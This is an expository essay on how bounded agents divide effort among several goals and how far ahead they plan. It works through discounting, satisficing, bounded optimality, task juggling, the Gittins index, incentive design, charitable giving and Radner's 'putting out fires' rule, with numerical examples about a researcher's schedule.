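# Planning horizons and the division of effort among several goals in bounded agents

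## Goals, time horizons and limited agents

A bounded agent is one whose time, information, memory or computing power limits what it can work out and do. People, animals, firms and computer programs are all bounded agents. Most have several goals at once, some due soon and some far off, and the effort they put into one goal is unavailable for the others. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have built models of how such an agent divides its effort and how far ahead it should plan. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) similarly describes current AI agents (programs that use a large neural network to choose and carry out actions) as pursuing goals that are often underspecified or in conflict, with bounded resources.

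A researcher has a report due on Friday, a book due in two years and one free working day, Wednesday. An hour on the report has an obvious use, while an hour on the book makes no difference that anyone would notice this week. The same will be true next week, so if she always does the more pressing task, she may never write the book. But if she spends all of Wednesday on the book, she may not finish the report in time. She also cannot compare every possible schedule. Even with only two options a day, the roughly 500 working days before the book is due allow about 10^150 schedules, and she would spend all of Wednesday comparing them instead of working.

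### Four meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon", a natural one for describing the researcher's trouble, can mean at least four different things. The first is search depth, the number of successive steps an agent simulates before it acts (in two-player games a step is a ply, one move by one player). The second is how strongly the agent discounts delay, or how much less a reward counts because it comes later. The third is the goal horizon, the date at which a goal pays off or falls due. The fourth is how long an agent stays committed to a plan before it reconsiders.

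The horizon of a goal, the weight an agent gives to the future, the depth of its search and the length of its commitment vary independently. Two writers may sign the same contract for a book due in two years, and so have the same goal horizon, while one cares far less than the other about events that far off. A navigation program may compute a route of forty turns and recompute it at every junction, which combines a deep search with a commitment of one step. Someone who resolves, after a minute's thought, to write every morning until the summer combines a shallow search with a long commitment.

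An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future the consequences of an action enter its calculation. This can be further than the agent simulates. It may simulate two steps and then roughly estimate the value of the position it has reached, which brings much later consequences into the calculation. Showing how much can depend on that estimate requires a little formalism.

### Discounted value and the effective horizon

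A sequential decision problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. In the researcher's case, the state consists of the day and how much of the report and the book is done, the action is how the researcher divides the next working day between them, and the main rewards arrive on Friday and in two years. Most of the theory assumes that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

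To compare policies, the agent needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is to multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on then has the discounted value

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and where the rewards are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. If the reward is one unit in every period for ever, the sum comes to 1/(1−γ). Theorists use that figure as a rough effective horizon, because the endless discounted stream is worth the same as that many periods without discounting. With γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 periods, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100. It is only rough. The weights do not fall to zero at the effective horizon, and in both cases more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it.

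Small differences in γ matter a great deal when the periods are short. Suppose that the researcher discounts by 0.99 per working day. The book's reward, 500 working days away, then counts today for 0.99^500 of its full size, or about 0.7 per cent. Even if finishing the book is worth a hundred times as much to her as finishing the report, the report weighs more. If she discounts by 0.999 per day, the book keeps 61 per cent of its value and easily outweighs the report. (It doesn't follow that she should work on the book today, since that depends on what a day's work would add to each.)

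None of this fixes how many steps she simulates. An agent with γ = 0.99 that looks at today and tomorrow covers weights of 1 and 0.99 out of a total of 100, so about 98 per cent of what it cares about lies beyond its search. It is patient, and it searches only two steps ahead. Such an agent can still act sensibly if it has a good estimate of how well placed it will be after tomorrow. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), suggested an arrangement of this kind as a middle ground between ignoring the future and planning all of it. The agent gives each choice a payoff with two components, the immediate payoff, which Simon likened to consumption, and the position in which the choice leaves the agent for later, which he likened to saving. In present-day notation the value of a state s is

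V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ].

Computing V(next state) exactly would require solving the whole remaining problem, so the shallow agent uses an estimate instead. The researcher's estimate could be as simple as the number of finished pages.

Simon's illustration was a chess game in which the players collect a payment every ten moves according to the pieces they still have. A player might plan as far as the next payment and add an estimate of how good the position will be then. He observed that discounting makes errors in this estimate less important. Such errors therefore matter more for agents with distant goals, which discount less. With γ = 0.5, the first two steps cover three quarters of the total weight, so a bad estimate does limited harm, whereas with γ = 0.99 almost everything depends on the estimate. For an impatient agent, deep search may be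 pointless, because at γ = 0.5 a reward thirty steps away counts for less than a billionth of its size.

### Satisficing

In principle, an agent can solve a sequential decision problem exactly by starting at the last period and working backward. Simon illustrated this with the sale of a house. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price and takes the best offer above it, or waits if there is none. Suppose she has three days, each day brings one offer of $100,000, $150,000 or $200,000 with equal probability, and on the third day she must accept whatever she is offered. The average offer on the third day is $150,000, so she should refuse $100,000 on the second. If she follows that rule, she can expect about $166,700 on average by waiting until the second day, so on the first day she should accept only $200,000. The best acceptance price on any day equals the amount she can expect to get by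 waiting.

The arithmetic is easy, but the seller has to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon doubted that real sellers know these probabilities, and he found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. His less well-informed seller limits her planning horizon by picking a later date and a price at which she could certainly sell by then. She starts with a high acceptance price and raises or lowers it as offers come in.

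Simon later called this kind of conduct satisficing. An agent that satisfices has an aspiration level, the lowest value it counts as good enough. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. This can greatly reduce the number of options it has to examine. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 variations. In two positions he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one reduced the lines he had to examine to fewer than a hundred.

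When an agent has several goals, each goal i has its own aspiration level kᵢ, and an option is satisfactory if its payoff Vᵢ is at least kᵢ for every i. The agent needs no exchange rate between goals. Simon's example is a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, and has no common unit for them. A year later he applied similar reasoning to a foraging organism with several needs. Our researcher might require a report with no missing sections and two new pages of the book. Spending all eight hours on the report would not meet both requirements. Five hours on the report and three on the book might, and if so she stops looking, even though four hours on each might have been better.

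Simon allowed two responses when no option meets the agent's aspiration levels. The levels may fall, as they tend to do when satisfactory options are hard to find, just as they tend to rise when such options are easy to find. Or the agent may widen the set of options it considers. The researcher, for example, could ask a colleague to draw up the tables. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening the search.

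In *Satisficing*, a lecture from the mid-1970s, the economist Roy Radner doubted that agents with conflicting goals have a single consistent ranking of outcomes. They may deal with the conflict by switching attention and effort from one goal to another over time, so their choices need not be transitive. Such an agent may choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. Radner also thought it poor advice to recommend that a manager use the solution to a problem that nobody has a prospect of solving in the next hundred years.

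Satisficing requires little of an agent with several goals, which also makes it a weak standard. It does not rank satisfactory plans, and it offers little guidance on where to set the aspiration levels. In some problems these levels have a firm basis. Radner recalls that an agent who draws offers from one known distribution, at a constant cost per draw, does best by stopping at the first offer above a fixed level. But he adds that in some simple and plausible search problems, no aspiration level describes the best policy.

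### Bounded optimality

Computer scientists wanted a standard for judging designs, and Russell and Subramanian complained in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that work on satisficing had produced no general prescriptive framework. They start from the classical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, which takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. No real agent does this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but perhaps 10^50 times too late.

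One remedy is to have the agent choose its computations as carefully as its actions. This only moves the problem up a level, since choosing computations takes computation too, and it is often the harder of the two tasks. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs. Take a machine M, the set of programs that M can run, and a set of environments **E** with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs

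l* = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**).

Some program always meets this standard, at least on a machine with finite memory, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run. Finding that program can be hard, since a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which of them plays chess best.

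They did solve smaller cases. Suppose an agent has three procedures for making a decision, with expected qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is fixed and known, the agent should run the best procedure that finishes in time, so with six seconds it runs the one of quality 0.5. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. The procedure of quality 0.7 finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.21. If the agent instead runs all three from shortest to longest and acts on the best result it has at the deadline, the expected value is 0.25. So the highest-quality procedure is not always the one to run, and the best program depends on the deadline as well as on the machine.

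For an agent with several goals, bounded optimality is in one respect far more demanding than satisficing. The utility function assigns one number to an entire history of the world, so someone must already have decided how much worse the report can be in exchange for a better book. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a constraint on the utility function, describing how an action's value depends on when it happens. But in their account the designer supplies the utility function, and the agent may contain no representation of it. A program that works on the book in the mornings and on everything else in the afternoons could be bounded-optimal without ever comparing the value of its goals.

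### Resource rationality

Psychologists took over the idea and applied it to the one architecture they could not redesign. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define a resource-rational mind as the biologically feasible mind that achieves the highest expected utility over a lifetime. Since nobody can compute that, they break life into episodes and ask which heuristic, or rule of thumb, would be best for a single decision:

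h* = the heuristic h with the highest { expected utility of the result − expected cost of running h }.

The formula subtracts an opportunity cost, at a rate per unit, for the time and attention that a person spends on this decision and so can't spend on later ones. (The value of computation involves the same subtraction. It is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of that thinking.) The agent's other goals help to set the rate. For the researcher, the opportunity cost of an hour of planning is whatever that hour would have added to the report or the book.

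How carefully an agent should plan depends on how much her time is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick rule for dividing the day takes her ten minutes and yields a plan worth 90, while a careful schedule takes two hours and yields a plan worth 100. If an hour is worth 12, subtracting the value of the planning time leaves 88 for the quick rule and 76 for the careful schedule. If an hour is worth 3, the figures are 89.5 and 94, so she should schedule carefully. The two methods break even when an hour is worth about 5.5.

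On Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, learning and development have already largely produced the rule people use, so people need not perform this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths also point out that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the bounded-optimal strategy in certain problems where gathering information takes resources, so the standards sometimes lead to the same conduct.

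They offer resource rationality as a method for turning assumptions about the mind into exact models, and expressly not as a new standard for grading human judgment. In their five-step procedure, the modeller describes the problem that some mental capacity solves, assumes a set of available operations with their costs, derives the best algorithm under those assumptions, compares its predictions with human behaviour, and, if the predictions fail, revises the assumptions and tries again.

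### The problem of freely chosen costs

The main objection to the last of those steps is that almost any behaviour will come out as resource-rational if the modeller may choose the costs after seeing it. In the example above, the quick rule is rational if the researcher's time is worth more than 5.5 an hour, and the careful schedule is rational if it is worth less. An observer who sees her use the quick rule and concludes that her time must be worth more than 5.5 an hour has restated her behaviour without explaining it. If she spends Wednesday answering email instead, the observer can posit a high cost of starting difficult work. The problem is not limited to costs. A person who underuses stated probabilities may be applying the best rule to a distorted impression of them, or a poor rule to an accurate one, and the choices alone may not show which.

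Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends starting with the optimal model and adding limits only where people depart from it. He argues that models positing greater rationality are preferable because they are easier to falsify. This is a good reason to try the more rational models first, but it does not show that people actually have the limits a modeller adds at the end to make the model fit.

The better reply is that the costs must be measured independently of the behaviour they are used to explain. An experimenter can measure how long an operation takes, or what a person will give up to avoid it, in a separate task, and then hold that figure fixed while predicting new behaviour. The theory can then fail, and sometimes does. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving, people gather more evidence before deciding than would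 maximise their reward rate. Costs are easier to measure in software, because a log can record the computing time each operation took, although the value of that time still depends on what else the program could have done with it. People are harder to measure, and Lieder and Griffiths allow that exhaustion and brain development can change a person's limits enough to require a fresh analysis. A modeller who appeals to such a change needs to have measured it too.

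## When to divide effort and when to concentrate it

The researcher can spend her free Wednesday on the report, the book, or both. The best choice depends first on the shape of the returns, meaning how the value of each goal grows with the hours she puts into it.

### Equal marginal returns

The marginal return on a goal is what one more unit of effort adds to it. Suppose the researcher has 10 hours, and h hours of work are worth 12√h to her on the report and 6√h on the book. Both goals have diminishing returns, since each hour adds less than the one before. The first hour on the report adds 12 and the tenth adds only 1.9, while the first hour on the book adds 6. She should therefore give the book some time, even though any given number of hours is worth twice as much on the report.

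If another minute would add more to the book than to the report, she gains by moving time from the report to the book until the marginal returns are equal. After h hours, the marginal return is 6/√h on the report and 3/√h on the book, so they are equal when the report has four times as many hours as the book. That means 8 hours for the report and 2 for the book, with a marginal return of about 2.1 an hour on each. The total return is 42.4, against 37.9 if she puts everything into the report and 40.2 if she splits the day evenly.

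Some goals should still get nothing. Suppose she could also tidy her files, which is worth a steady 2 an hour. With 10 hours she should leave the files alone, because she would lose more than 2 by taking an hour from the report or the book. With 11.25 hours, the marginal returns on the report and the book would both fall to 2, so she should spend any time beyond that on the files. A shortage of time, rather than a goal's low value, may therefore lead an agent to neglect the goal entirely.

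When returns do not diminish, there is no reason to divide effort. If the report were worth 12 an hour and the book 6 an hour, however long she worked on them, she should spend all ten hours on the report. Concentration matters even more when returns increase. If h hours on either goal are worth h², ten hours on one goal are worth 100 and an even split is worth 50. The even split is the worst division she could choose, even though the marginal returns there are equal, at 10 an hour each. She can use equal marginal returns to find the best division only when returns diminish.

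### Goals that pay only when finished

Many goals yield nothing until they are complete. Suppose an agent has 10 hours and two goals, each worth 20 after 6 hours of work and nothing before that. Splitting the time evenly yields nothing. Spending 6 hours on one goal yields 20, and the remaining 4 hours help with the other only if the agent can return to it later. With 2 more hours, the agent could complete both goals and gain another 20, so the value of extra time is very uneven in such cases.

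An agent that always spends its next hour where that hour adds most also does badly with threshold goals. Suppose the researcher has the report, worth 12√h, and a grant application that is worth nothing until she has spent six hours on it and 20 after that. Her next hour always adds something to the report, while the first five hours on the application add nothing, so she spends all ten hours on the report, for a total value of 37.9. Six hours on the application and four on the report would give 20 + 24 = 44. To find that plan, she must either simulate six hours of work or have a good estimate of what a half-finished application is worth.

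Returns often increase at first and diminish later. The first hour on the book may go entirely to rereading the last chapter, the next two may produce most of the day's pages, and the fifth may produce very little. On any given day, she should then give the book either no time or enough to get well past the slow start, and she may do better by working on the two goals on different days than by splitting each day between them.

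### The cost of juggling

Even when an agent has settled how many hours to give each goal, the order of those hours can matter. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2012), in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, consider a worker with two projects that each take ten days. If she does them in turn, she finishes the first on day 10 and the second on day 20. If she alternates daily, she finishes the first on day 19, nine days later, and the second still on day 20.

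They extend the example to a worker who receives new projects faster than she can complete them, and who divides her effort equally among all the projects she has open. Let c be her capacity, the number of projects she could complete in a month if she opened them only as fast as she could finish them. (In their notation this is η/X, her rate of effort divided by the number of steps in a project.) If she opens ν projects a month, where ν is greater than c, she finishes ω a month, and ω is the solution smaller than ν of

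ω/c − log ω = ν/c − log ν.

The more projects she opens, the fewer she finishes. For a worker with a capacity of ten a month, the equation gives these figures:

| Projects opened per month | Projects finished per month | Time to finish a project opened at the end of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.1 | 2.6 months |
| 12 | 8.2 | 5.5 months |
| 20 | 4.1 | 47 months |

She works equally hard in every row. The missing output is in unfinished projects, which increase by about 16 a month when she opens 20 a month. The figures include no time lost in switching. In an extension, the economists assume that a worker forgets more of a project when she returns to it less often, which reduces her output further.

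Coviello and colleagues tested the equation on 21 judges at the Milan labour court. Between 2000 and 2005 the average judge's stock of active cases rose from about 150 to more than 300, and the time from first hearing to completion lengthened. If the equation is right, a regression of its left side on its right side should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The estimated slopes were 0.98 and 0.99, the intercepts were about −0.06, and the data did not reject the predicted values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two sides were bound to be close: the same estimate of a judge's capacity enters both, and the judges closed nearly as many cases as they opened. The same tests provide stronger evidence by rejecting the simpler hypothesis that judges close cases at the rate at which they open them. Coviello and colleagues also mention a companion study in which they found a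 large slowdown when parallel work increased for reasons outside the judges' control.

The economists suggest that people juggle projects, despite the delays this causes, because others pressure them to. Each client can press the worker to start on his project at once, which moves his project ahead but delays everyone else's. In their model, the worker always ends up with too many open projects, however hard it is to press her. The Milan judges told the economists that they felt pressure to be seen by the parties as working on every case. But Italian law also required the judges to open each case within 60 days, and the economists cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

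The case against juggling assumes that only finished projects have value. *Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010), an earlier version of the work, allows for value at intermediate steps, as when a judge issues a preliminary injunction early in a trial. The larger the share of value that comes from early steps, the more projects the worker should open. The worker in the last row of the table finishes only 4.1 projects a month, but by the paper's formula she gets 13.4 a month past the quarter mark, compared with 10 if she opened projects at her capacity. The gain is confined to early steps. She gets only 9 a month past the halfway mark, and no amount of this kind of juggling would raise that above 10.

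Our researcher can do better still if she is free to treat projects unequally. When a project's value comes from starting it and finishing it, Coviello and colleagues recommend starting each one as it arrives, then completing the queued projects one at a time. She could send each new co-author a one-page outline the same day and still write the papers one after another.

### The Gittins index

An agent that works on one project at a time still has to decide which to take up and when to drop it. In principle it has to consider all the projects together, and ten projects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that for an important class of problems the agent can avoid this by giving each project a number that depends on that project alone, now called the Gittins index, and always working on the project with the highest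 number. With ten projects of ten states each, the agent then needs only a hundred numbers, one for each state of each project.

The index is a kind of hourly wage, with both the earnings and the hours discounted. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, a Cambridge lecture, defines it as

index = the highest attainable value of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping),

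where the agent may choose any rule for when to stop, provided that the rule uses only what it has learned by then. Equivalently, it is the largest fee per step that a gambler would pay for the right to work on the project and quit whenever he liked.

For a project that pays r on completion after t days of work, the index comes to

rγᵗ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵗ),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.99 per day, and that the researcher must choose between a book review worth 10 that takes 5 days and a chapter worth 30 that takes 20. The review has an index of 1.94 and the chapter one of 1.35, so she should write the review first. But the chapter's index rises as the remaining work shrinks, and with 14 days to go it reaches 1.99. If the review arrives when she is already six days into the chapter, she should finish the chapter. By the same reasoning she would never alternate between two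 identical ten-day projects, because after one day's work on either of them its index is the higher.

Uncertainty makes the rule less obvious. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use a puzzle called Pandora's box, in which an agent pays to open boxes and may keep the contents of only one. The agent already has an open box containing 10. Two closed boxes each cost 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which would gain it 1 on average after the cost, compared with 0.6 for box 2.

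The index of a closed box is the sure amount at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. For box 1 the index is 12, because half of the difference between 14 and 12 equals the cost of 1. For box 2 it is 13, because a fifth of the difference between 18 and 13 equals the cost. So the agent should open box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, which yields 11.4 on average. The reverse order yields 11.3, because an agent that finds 14 in box 1 stops there and gives up its chance of the 18. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that in other examples the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

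The index also includes the value of learning. Weber compares two drugs, using a discount factor of 0.9. One has had 2 successes and 3 failures, and the other 6 successes and 7 failures, so on a uniform prior their estimated chances of success are 43 and 47 per cent. The doctor should still try the first drug next, because its index is slightly higher (0.5163 against 0.5156). Less is known about it, so a trial may reveal that it is good enough to use many times. For the same reason, an agent may do well to spend some time on a goal it has hardly tried, even if that goal looks slightly worse than its others.

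All this holds only if the agent works on one project at a time, knows the relevant probabilities, discounts every reward by the same constant factor, and faces an unlimited future. The projects must not affect one another, and each must stay unchanged when the agent is not working on it. Outside these conditions, the rule may still serve as an approximation. Scully and Terenin acknowledge that it is exactly optimal for only a limited range of problems, but they recommend it as a design principle for harder ones, including some scheduling problems where it performs well but is not optimal.

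A switching penalty breaks the index rule because a project's value then depends on whether the agent is already working on it. Suppose that project A yields rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 4 over four hours of work, project B yields 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the discount factor is 0.9 per hour. When a project's rewards only decline, its index is its next reward, so the agent alternates between the projects, for a total of 40.1. Doing all of A and then all of B yields 39.1. If each switch carries a penalty of 1, alternating takes seven switches and the total falls to 35.4, while finishing A before starting B takes one switch and yields 38.5. Alternating is better only if the penalty is less than about 0.25. There is no simple correction to the rule, because finding the best policy with switching penalties is computationally infeasible in general.

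The rule also fails when projects change while the agent works on something else, as friendships and gardens do. The index measures the gains from working on a project but leaves out the losses from neglecting it. Mathematicians call such projects restless bandits, and *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023) reviews a large literature on index rules for them.

### Rewarding what can be measured

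The agents discussed so far know what each goal is worth. An employee, however, knows mainly what her employer pays for, and the employer can pay only for what he can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers would respond by neglecting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not measure.

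In their model, an employee chooses how much attention to give each task, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on the total. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured results. Because she dislikes risk, a bonus based on a noisy measure has a cost. With a single measure, this cost is ½ra²σ², where r is her aversion to risk, a is the bonus rate and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. An employer who could reward every task accurately would do so. If one task is very hard to measure, a bonus for it costs too much, and a large bonus for an easily measured task then draws attention away from the hard-to-measure one. So the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for the employee's attention.

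The earlier figures show how a fixed wage can be best. Suppose a teacher has 10 hours, and the school values h hours on test material at 12√h and h hours on everything else at 6√h. If she is paid by test scores alone, she spends all 10 hours on test material, and the school gets 37.9. On a fixed wage she gains nothing by favouring either, so she may as well divide her time as the school would like, and if she still works 10 hours, the school gets 42.4. She might work less hard without a bonus, but the fixed wage is still better for the school as long as she works more than 8 hours.

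The employer can also restrict the activities that compete for the employee's attention, or divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry in which firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when some aspects of selling were hard to measure. This fits the theory but does not directly show where the sales staff put their effort.

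Measurement can also distort the choice between long and short projects. In the model of Coviello and colleagues, a worker paid the same amount for each project she completes, whatever its difficulty, never works on projects above a certain length. If her employer instead penalises the average time that projects take, she works on all of them. The same problem can arise when a person sets her own targets. If the researcher judges each day by the number of tasks she crosses off, she will never spend a morning on the book.

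### One charity or several

Philosophers and economists have argued over whether a donor with a fixed sum should divide it among charities, an unusually pure case of the same question. Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that she should give it all to one charity. Suppose she plans to give first to CARE, which fights starvation, and then to the American Cancer Society. If a stranger gave CARE the same amount as her planned gift, she would not conclude that CARE no longer needed her money. Her own first gift makes no more difference to CARE's needs than the stranger's would, so it gives her no reason to send her second gift elsewhere.

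The argument holds even if charities have diminishing returns, provided the donor gives too little to change those returns much. Suppose two charities each have a budget of $100 million and do good in proportion to the square root of their budgets, but a further dollar does 1 per cent more good at the first. A gift of $1,000 lowers the marginal return at the first charity by about 0.0005 per cent, and it would take about $2 million to make the two marginal returns equal. Returns are therefore constant in practice for an ordinary donor, so the whole donation should go to the better charity.

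Little of this applies to how people divide their own time. The researcher supplies every hour her book will get, so her own work lowers the return on further hours. Unlike the small donor, she therefore has a reason to divide her effort. Landsburg's conclusion applies to her mainly when she is one contributor among thousands, such as when she chooses between two large volunteer projects.

Econlib (2008) restates Landsburg's result as holding under weak assumptions, and notes that people more commonly give small amounts to many charities. Some may give partly to show loyalty to several causes, or for the pleasure of helping each one. These donors are not making a mistake about returns, because Landsburg's argument concerns donors who care only about the good their money does.

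Uncertainty about which charity is best does not by itself justify splitting a donation. Suppose that, with a given sum, one charity has an even chance of doing 12 units of good and otherwise does none, while another is certain to do 5. The first does 6 units on average, and splitting the sum equally does 5.5, so giving it all to the first is better. Uncertainty does matter if the donor can learn from her first gift where to send the next, as the doctor learns from each trial of a drug. But she would learn very little from a small gift to a large charity, and could learn more by reading the charity's evaluations.

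A donor who dislikes risk might still prefer to split her gifts, because doing so makes it less likely that she does no good at all. Lara Buchak has argued that a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes, even when it measures those outcomes in units of utility. Snowden (2015) answers that such caution is unjustified when the agent's preferences are purely altruistic. Snowden (2019) likewise distinguishes choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others, and holds that one should maximise expected welfare in the second case. His position is easier to accept because splitting reduces the donor's risk of achieving nothing but hardly changes the risk faced by the people in need, who already depend on thousands of donors.

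The argument that donors should split their giving because they have several values is harder to dismiss. A donor may care about disease, crime and poverty and see no reason to choose among them. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* replies that she should concentrate on whichever problem is most pressing or easiest to make progress on at the time. To do that, she must be able to compare a small reduction in disease with a small reduction in crime. If she has no exchange rate between them, as Simon's job-seeker has none between salary and climate, there may be no single charity with the highest marginal return. This still does not show that she should split her donation. Simon's alternative was to bring each goal up to a satisfactory level, and a $100 gift will not do that for crime or disease. She could instead set a minimum for her own contribution to each cause,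 but then she cares about her part in the result as well as the result.

In *On giving to charity*, Salmon rejects the premise that the total a person gives is fixed. Someone who has already given to one charity may respond to a second appeal with money she would otherwise have spent on herself. In that case the second gift takes nothing from the first charity, and a rule against giving to both would reduce the total charities receive. This may well be right about how people behave, but it leaves open how she should divide a sum she has already decided to give.

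The argument also weakens as the sums donated grow. Giving What We Can points out that if every donor followed it, the best charity would eventually have all the money it could use well, and later donors would turn to another. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can by itself reduce the marginal return until another charity is the better choice. Snowden therefore thinks the most persuasive reasons for supporting several charities apply to large grant-making institutions, not typical individuals. In the example of the two $100 million charities, a donor with $1,000 should give all of it to the first, while a foundation with $50 million should give about $26.2 million to the first and $23.8 million to the second.

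## Keeping several goals above a minimum when neglect is costly

A garden or a friendship gets worse when neglected, so an agent with several such goals cannot set one aside and expect it to stay the same. The agent may also care more about keeping each goal from failing than about getting the most out of them. Some very simple rules do this well, and in 1956 Simon described an agent that follows one.

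### Simon's foraging organism

Simon's organism has several needs, such as food and water, and wanders through a maze of branching paths. Only a small fraction p of the branching points have food. The organism can take any of d paths from each point, see v moves ahead, and make H moves after a meal before it starves.

Every move brings d^v new points into view at the edge of its sight, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p)^(d^v). Since it needs v moves to reach any food it sees, it has H − v moves in which to see some. Its chance of surviving until the next meal is therefore

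P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v)d^v).

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths leave each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves to find food. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, so the chance of starving is about one in 22,000 (Simon gave a rounder figure of one in 10,000). With a third more time to search, the risk falls to about one in 600,000. If the organism still has 100 moves but sees four moves ahead, the risk falls below one in 10^40. Seeing one move further helps so much because each move then reveals ten times as many new points, and looking further has no downside in the model.

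A second need complicates this only a little. If water is as scarce as food, and the organism can look for both on the same walk, the risks of running out of each roughly add up, to about one in 11,000. When it sees food down one path and water down another, it can go to whichever it is closer to running out of. It needs neither an overall utility function nor an exchange rate between food and water. In *Models of my life 3*, part of his memoirs, Simon described the model as a workable design for a creature that has to meet many needs without superhuman powers of computation.

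Simon also turned the model into a short story. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms, connected by glass doors that he can open from one side only. He can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass, and a few of the rooms have a meal on the table. He spends about three hours a day looking for meals and ten hours wandering and daydreaming. One day he walks past a table because it has rye bread and he would like white. At first his new tastes only use up some of his idle time, but Simon hints that they will cause trouble later. By the model's formula, if the organism in the maze accepted only half of the food it found, p would halve, and its chance of starving would rise from one in 22,000 to about one in 150.

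### Putting out fires

The organism can meet several needs on one walk, but a manager who spends the week on one department usually does nothing for the others, which may deteriorate. Radner and Rothschild (1975), in *On the allocation of effort*, studied an agent in this position. It has several activities, each with a level of performance, and attends to exactly one in each period. The performance of activity i changes randomly, rising by ηᵢ on average in a period when the agent attends to it and falling by ξᵢ on average when the agent neglects it. The agent survives if no activity's performance ever falls to zero.

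Under the "putting out fires" rule, the agent always attends to the activity with the lowest level, staying with its present activity if that one ties for lowest. The agent only has to see which activity is lowest. It needs no forecasts and does not have to know η or ξ.

If the agent spends a share aᵢ of its time on activity i, that activity grows on average by

aᵢηᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)ξᵢ = aᵢ(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) − ξᵢ

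per period. An agent that puts out fires always helps whichever activity is furthest behind, so the levels stay close together and the activities must all grow at one common rate, g. Setting the expression above equal to g gives aᵢ = (g + ξᵢ)/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ). Since the shares add up to 1,

g = (1 − Σ ξᵢ/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ)) / Σ 1/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ).

The fraction ξᵢ/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) is the share of the agent's time needed to hold activity i at a constant level. If these shares add up to less than 1, the agent has time to spare and g is positive. Radner states that in this case the long-run shares and the growth rate almost surely equal those given here.

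Suppose the researcher now runs a laboratory and teaches a course, and scores each in points. The laboratory gains 3 points in a week when she attends to it and loses 1 in a week when she does not. The course likewise gains 2 or loses 2. Holding the laboratory steady takes a quarter of her time and holding the course steady takes half, which leaves a quarter spare, so g = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 points a week. She spends 37.5 per cent of her time on the laboratory and 62.5 per cent on the course. The course gets more time even though a week's work adds less to it. An agent that equalised marginal returns would tend to put more time where its work added more.

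Now she agrees to edit a journal, which gains 2 points a week with attention and loses 1 without. Holding the journal steady takes a third of her time, so the three activities together need about 108 per cent of it. The formula gives g = (−1/12)/(5/6) = −0.1, so she cannot sustain all three.

No other rule would save her, because an agent that cannot survive by putting out fires cannot survive by any rule, according to a theorem Radner reports. If all the levels start above zero and each activity has some chance of not declining in a period of neglect, putting out fires gives the agent a chance of surviving whenever g is positive, and no rule gives it a chance when g is not positive.

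We can see why by weighting each activity's level by 1/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) and adding up the results. The weights are 1/4 for the laboratory, 1/4 for the course and 1/3 for the journal. A week on the laboratory changes the weighted total by 3/4 − 2/4 − 1/3, a week on the course changes it by −1/4 + 2/4 − 1/3, and a week on the journal changes it by −1/4 − 2/4 + 2/3. Each sum is −1/12, so whatever she does, the total falls by an average of a twelfth of a point a week, and eventually some activity must fail. When g is positive, the total grows whatever the agent does, and putting out fires guards against the remaining danger, that one activity collapses while the others do well.

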